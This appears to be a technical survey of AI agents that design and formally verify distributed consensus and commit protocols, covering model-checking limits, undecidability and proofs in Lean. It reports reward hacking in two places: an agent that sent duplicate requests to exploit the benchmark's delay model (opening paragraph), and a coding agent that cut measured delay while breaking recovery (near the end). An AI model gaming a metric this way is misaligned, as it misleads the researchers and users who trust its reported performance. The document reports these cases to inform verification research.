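The search also exploited a flaw in its reward. The benchmark added a random delay to each message separately, so the agent sent two copies of each request to the same destination and used whichever arrived first. This lowered the measured delay but would probably not help on a real network, where messages sent together usually arrive together. The researchers found the trick by reading the code and removed it. A safety proof would not have caught it, because sending a request twice need not violate any safety property.

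Other systems check work before it is complete. VerMCTS, by Vaz and colleagues, combines a language model with tree search and uses a verifier to evaluate partial programs. In IDS, by Burgelin and colleagues, agents write a program and its proof together and use the unfinished proof to guide the search. Both systems can abandon a bad candidate early. Hui and colleagues propose a similar check for GGMS, using the SMT solver Z3 to prove that no protocol containing the frozen answers can succeed in a given scenario. This would replace the exhaustive tree search that currently decides when to unfreeze an answer.

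## What a verified protocol is and is not proved to do

Passing a model checker shows that a model of the protocol satisfies a stated list of properties for the numbers of machines checked. The protocol can still fail with one more machine, on a network that behaves differently from the model, or in a way the listed properties don't rule out.

### Protocols that work only at small sizes

Hui and colleagues checked the protocols from GGMS, their tree-search system, on at most four machines. Some protocols work at these sizes and fail at the next. Take FloodSet with exactly three rounds, and let any number of machines crash as long as one survives. The protocol passes with two, three and four machines, because disagreement requires a crash in every round and at least two survivors. With five, suppose only machine 5 starts with 0:

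1. Machine 5 crashes in round 1 after reaching only machine 4.
2. Machine 4 crashes in round 2 after reaching only machine 3.
3. Machine 3 crashes in round 3 after reaching only machine 2.

Machine 2 then decides 0 and machine 1 decides 1.

A protocol that GGMS learned for four machines cannot run on five, because its table has answers only for lists of four states. According to Hui and colleagues, human designers usually extend a small solution by working out the idea behind it, restating that idea for any number of machines, and proving the general version. Hui and colleagues expect that language models could help with the restatement.

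Dora, the search program of Vaz and colleagues, writes its rules in terms of N, the number of machines, and F, the largest number of faults the designer plans for, so its algorithms can run at any size. In the main experiments, its checker, Dave, tested them with three machines and two faults and with four machines and three faults. For omission failures, in which a machine may fail to send or receive individual messages, Dave used two machines with one fault and three with two. N − F is 1 in all of these cases, so the checks cannot distinguish a rule that waits for N − F messages from a rule that waits for one message.

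Dora's best algorithm for omission failures becomes unsafe if the designer plans for too few faults. A machine forwards a value once it has received N − F copies, where N is the number of machines and F is the number of faults planned for, and it delivers the value whether or not it has forwarded it. With three machines configured for two faults, one copy is enough, so every machine forwards before it delivers. If the same machines are configured for only one fault, forwarding requires two copies. A faulty sender could then reach only machine 2, which would deliver the value without forwarding it, while machine 3 would time out and deliver "sender faulty". Vaz and colleagues therefore require F = N − 1, and they wrote a separate proof of correctness for this algorithm.

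### Why checking every size is undecidable

A model checker can check a protocol running on any fixed number of machines if the model has finitely many states. Checking it for every number of machines at once is undecidable in general, meaning no program can give the right answer for every protocol.

A row of machines can run a computer program by passing messages, with each machine storing one cell of the computer's memory. With n machines, the program has n cells. If the bad event is the program halting, the protocol is safe at every size exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program halts, so none can decide whether every such protocol is safe at every size. According to *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012), the problem remains undecidable even when the machines have constant size, sit in a ring and communicate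 through a single token.

Verification is decidable for many restricted classes of protocol, though. One way to show this is to find a cutoff, which *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) defines as a number k such that a property holds at every size if and only if it holds with k machines. Many algorithms for mutual exclusion, which lets only one machine at a time use a resource, have cutoffs. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) states that once a cutoff is known, checking all sizes is decidable if and only if checking a fixed size is.

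Every protocol trivially has a cutoff for every safety property. If the property fails at some size, that size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, any number is. But finding a cutoff this way requires already knowing whether the property holds at every size. A useful theorem derives the cutoff from the form of the protocol, as researchers have done for a family of consensus algorithms that includes Ben-Or's.

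The cutoff can also be too large to use. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which a machine can reach the error state only if there are at least 16 machines, so checks with up to 15 would pass. For broadcast protocols in general, cutoffs can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Neither Hui and colleagues nor Vaz and colleagues prove a cutoff for their protocols, so a successful check with four machines does not show that the protocol is correct with five.

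Another approach treats the number of machines as an unknown. A threshold automaton, for example, counts how many machines are in each state instead of tracking them individually. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) illustrates the approach with weak consensus. Each of n machines votes 0 or 1. At most t of them are faulty, where n is greater than 3t, and a faulty machine may send different votes to different machines. A machine adopts a value if it receives at least n − t votes for it, and otherwise reports that there is no agreement.

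For any n greater than 3t, two honest machines never adopt different values. Let f be the actual number of faulty machines. If one honest machine adopts 0, at least n − t − f honest machines voted for 0. If another adopts 1, at least n − t − f honest machines voted for 1. There are only n − f honest machines, and each votes once, so 2(n − t − f) ≤ n − f. This gives n ≤ 2t + f ≤ 3t, which contradicts n > 3t.

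Larger protocols quickly become too complex for such models. Eichler and Jacobs therefore let a designer check one module at a time, then replace it with a single step that all machines take together. They proved that adding these steps makes the problem undecidable again in general, but their method can solve it if there is a known limit on the number of them.

### Failures and delays outside the model

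Dave simulates a crash at every possible moment, but for each model it randomly picks the order in which a machine sends its messages. A machine that crashes partway through sending has reached only the recipients at the start of its list. If the order is 2, 3, 4, the message can reach nobody, machine 2, machines 2 and 3, or all three. The other four combinations, such as machine 4 alone, never occur in that check.

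Dave also tests a faulty sender with only one representative choice of faulty machines among the rest, because the rest all run the same code. This shortcut is safe if swapping two of those machines makes no difference, but swapping them can matter when the sending order is fixed. Suppose there are four machines and machine 2 is the representative. In one important case, the sender reaches only machine 2, which then crashes too. Dave covers this case only if machine 2 comes before machines 3 and 4 in the order, which happens a third of the time. An algorithm that fails only in this case could therefore pass.

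Dora discards every algorithm that Dave cannot finish checking within one minute. This limit may make Dora reject a correct algorithm, but it never lets a faulty one through. In the four main runs, Dora discarded only 4 of 17,365 algorithms for this reason.

Other omissions come from the model of the network. Uniform reliable broadcast requires that if any machine delivers a value, even one that later crashes, every working machine delivers it too. A textbook algorithm waits for copies from a majority of machines before delivering, while Dora's best algorithm waits for one copy. Vaz and colleagues explain that one is enough because links in their model never lose messages. If messages could be lost, a sender could deliver its own value and crash, all its messages could disappear, and no other machine would deliver the value.

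GGMS assumes that messages go missing only because of crashes. In its atomic commit protocol, a missing vote sends a machine to state b instead of a, but the second round ignores missing messages. Suppose three machines vote to commit and none crashes, but two messages arrive late. In round 1, machine 1 misses machine 2's vote and moves to b. In round 2, machine 2 misses machine 1's message, sees only a, and commits. Machines 1 and 3 see machine 1's b and abort. The check was correct for its model, which allowed at most one crash and no late messages.

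### From a verified design to running code

A proof about a model applies to a program only if the program behaves like the model. A table from GGMS is easy to copy exactly, but the check does not cover the code that someone still has to write to send messages, detect the end of a round and discard anything late. TraceFix's agents similarly departed from a verified protocol when they took its steps in the wrong order.

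Burgelin and colleagues faced a larger gap between the formal model and the code with A-GREEMENT, a consensus protocol designed by the language-model agents in their AI-GREEMENT system. The protocol has about 8,300 lines of Go code, and its formal model and proofs are about 98,000 lines of Lean. Lean checks the proofs, but a human expert had to check that the model matches the code.

Even when code matches the model, the proof applies to it only if the model's assumptions hold. A-GREEMENT keeps copies of a database on several machines, called replicas, and assumes that a crashed replica never restarts. Suppose a write is complete once two of three replicas have stored it in memory, and A and B have done so. If B then restarts with an empty memory, B and C form a majority without the write, and the database could lose it. The proof would still be valid, but the running system would no longer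 satisfy the proof's assumptions.

A tool can narrow the gap by proving the program itself correct. IDS, mentioned in the previous section, does this for distributed databases, starting from a specification written by people. Burgelin and colleagues leave open whether agents should write the code first and then formalise it, or derive the code and the model from the same outline.

### "Always abort" and missing properties

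The specification can also omit something that its designer wants. Hui and colleagues use four rules for atomic commit. A protocol that ignores every vote and always aborts satisfies three of them:

| Rule | Does "always abort" satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| No two machines decide differently | Yes |
| If any machine votes to abort, all abort | Yes |
| Every machine decides | Yes |
| If all vote to commit and no message goes missing, all commit | No |

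If the designer forgot the last rule, a protocol that always aborts would pass every remaining check with any number of machines and any pattern of lost messages. A database that used it would never save a change. In consensus, validity likewise excludes a protocol that always decides 0.

The last rule applies to very few scenarios. With three machines, two rounds and one possible crash, there are 152 scenarios, and "always abort" fails in only one of them. With four machines, four rounds and three possible crashes, it fails in one of about 1.5 million. This useless protocol would get a nearly perfect score on random tests, and even an exhaustive check would reject it only if the specification included the rule.

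Even the full specification allows a protocol to abort whenever a message does not arrive. The protocol GGMS found still commits after a second-round crash, but the specification did not require it to. A designer can look for such gaps by running the checker on deliberately useless protocols, then add a rule to exclude any that pass.

### AI-GREEMENT

Burgelin and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL presented AI-GREEMENT in October 2026. It gives a general coding agent notes on 22 published protocols, a code framework that handles networking and measurement, and a library of Lean definitions and proofs. If a candidate is fast enough, the system injects faults by stopping replicas until only a bare majority remains. The rate of completed requests must then recover to 90% of its earlier level.

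The table below compares A-GREEMENT's delays, averaged over six simulated networks with five or nine replicas, with those of the rival that had the lowest average delay. The last column gives the time within which 99% of operations finish.

| Workload | Rival | Average delay | 99% of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% writes | SwiftPaxos | 12.2% lower | 13.8% higher |
| 5% writes | Bodega | 33.3% lower | 30.1% lower |
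| Reads only | Bodega | about equal | about equal |

With 50% writes, A-GREEMENT's reads took 57 milliseconds on average compared with SwiftPaxos's 115, but its writes took 145 compared with 115.

The Lean proof covers linearizability, a safety property. It requires that clients always see results that a single copy of the database could have given by handling requests one at a time, in an order that respects real time. When a proof attempt gets stuck, the agent looks for a run that violates the property and then checks whether the fault lies in the protocol or in the Lean model. While building the library, the agents found four previously unreported flaws in published work:

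| Source of the flaw | What can happen |
|---|---|
| *EPaxos Revisited*, skipping commands by provisional ordering data | Two replicas run conflicting commands in opposite orders |
| *EPaxos Revisited*, skipping a command whose ordering is final | This hides an earlier command, and two replicas again run commands in opposite orders |
| Bodega, optional early reads | One read returns a new value, and a later read at the leader finds no value |
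| Bodega, client retries | The system runs one write twice and overwrites a newer value |

Replicas that run two commands in opposite orders can end up with different data. If one command sets a value to 1 and the other sets it to 2, each replica ends with the value set by the command it ran last.

The retry flaw occurs even when the replicas agree. One client writes 1, but the reply is late. A second client reads 1 and then writes 2. The first client stops waiting and resends its write under a new identifier, so the value goes back to 1. Every replica processes the same requests in the same order, so a specification that required only agreement would not have ruled this out.

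One of the researchers already knew about the early-read flaw, though the agent found it without a hint. A-GREEMENT inherited a flaw from Bodega, but the researchers removed that flaw before the final evaluation.

### What tests caught and what required proof

All four flaws can occur without a crash if certain messages are delayed at the wrong moment, so crashing replicas and measuring recovery would probably not reveal them. Only a proof can show that a protocol has no such flaws, though a lucky test could find one.

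Tests can expose failures that a safety proof does not cover. Before building AI-GREEMENT's special tools, Burgelin and colleagues asked a general-purpose coding agent to improve on SwiftPaxos over 20 rounds. The instructions required the protocol to tolerate crashes, but the agent decided whether to keep each new version based only on delays. The best version reduced the average delay by 8%, but versions from rounds 3 to 14 could stop serving clients even though a majority of replicas still worked. The causes were faults in registering clients, transferring data during recovery and managing connections between replicas.

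This was not a controlled comparison with AI-GREEMENT, because the general agent had neither the notes nor the code of two protocols that AI-GREEMENT builds on. It still shows that an agent can improve a measured score while breaking something the score does not include. A proof of linearizability would not have ruled out these failures, because linearizability only restricts the replies a database gives, and a database that never replies satisfies it.

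A-GREEMENT's proof also covers safety but not liveness. The evidence that the protocol keeps working comes from tests, including 27 recovery tests it passed during the search. In the final evaluation, the researchers crashed two of five replicas in each of nine runs, and the rate of completed requests returned to 90% of its original level within about three seconds of each crash. Those results do not guarantee recovery after every possible sequence of delays and crashes.

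### How much formal proof can cover

Recent work gives some reason to expect formal proof to cover more systems. Burgelin and colleagues report that people have often taken several months to write formal models and proofs of distributed protocols, whereas their agents designed, built and verified a protocol in a day. As recently as 2025, Cheng and colleagues described consensus in *Barbarians at the Gate* as a poor fit for AI-driven search, because its logic spans communication, stored state and failure handling. Eichler and Jacobs automate another part of the work, checking that a simplified module faithfully replaces the detailed one.

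Burgelin and colleagues are more cautious about the requirements themselves. People still chose the failure model, defined safety and reviewed the results. The agent's trick of sending each request twice, described in the previous section, exploited how the benchmark simulated delays. Separate hidden tests shared the benchmark's assumptions, so they could not rule out such tricks.

Consensus is unusually easy to specify, but even its definitions can be wrong. The standard definition of linearizability dates from 1990. Sela and colleagues corrected it in 2021, and AI-GREEMENT uses their version.

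Many other tasks have no agreed formal definition of success. When TraceFix coordinated seven agents writing a survey paper, the model checker could establish that the modelled protocol would not deadlock, but not that the survey was accurate, because nobody had a formal property for accuracy. Proofs that take less effort make it easier to verify the coordination, but someone would still have to define accuracy formally before a checker could test for it.
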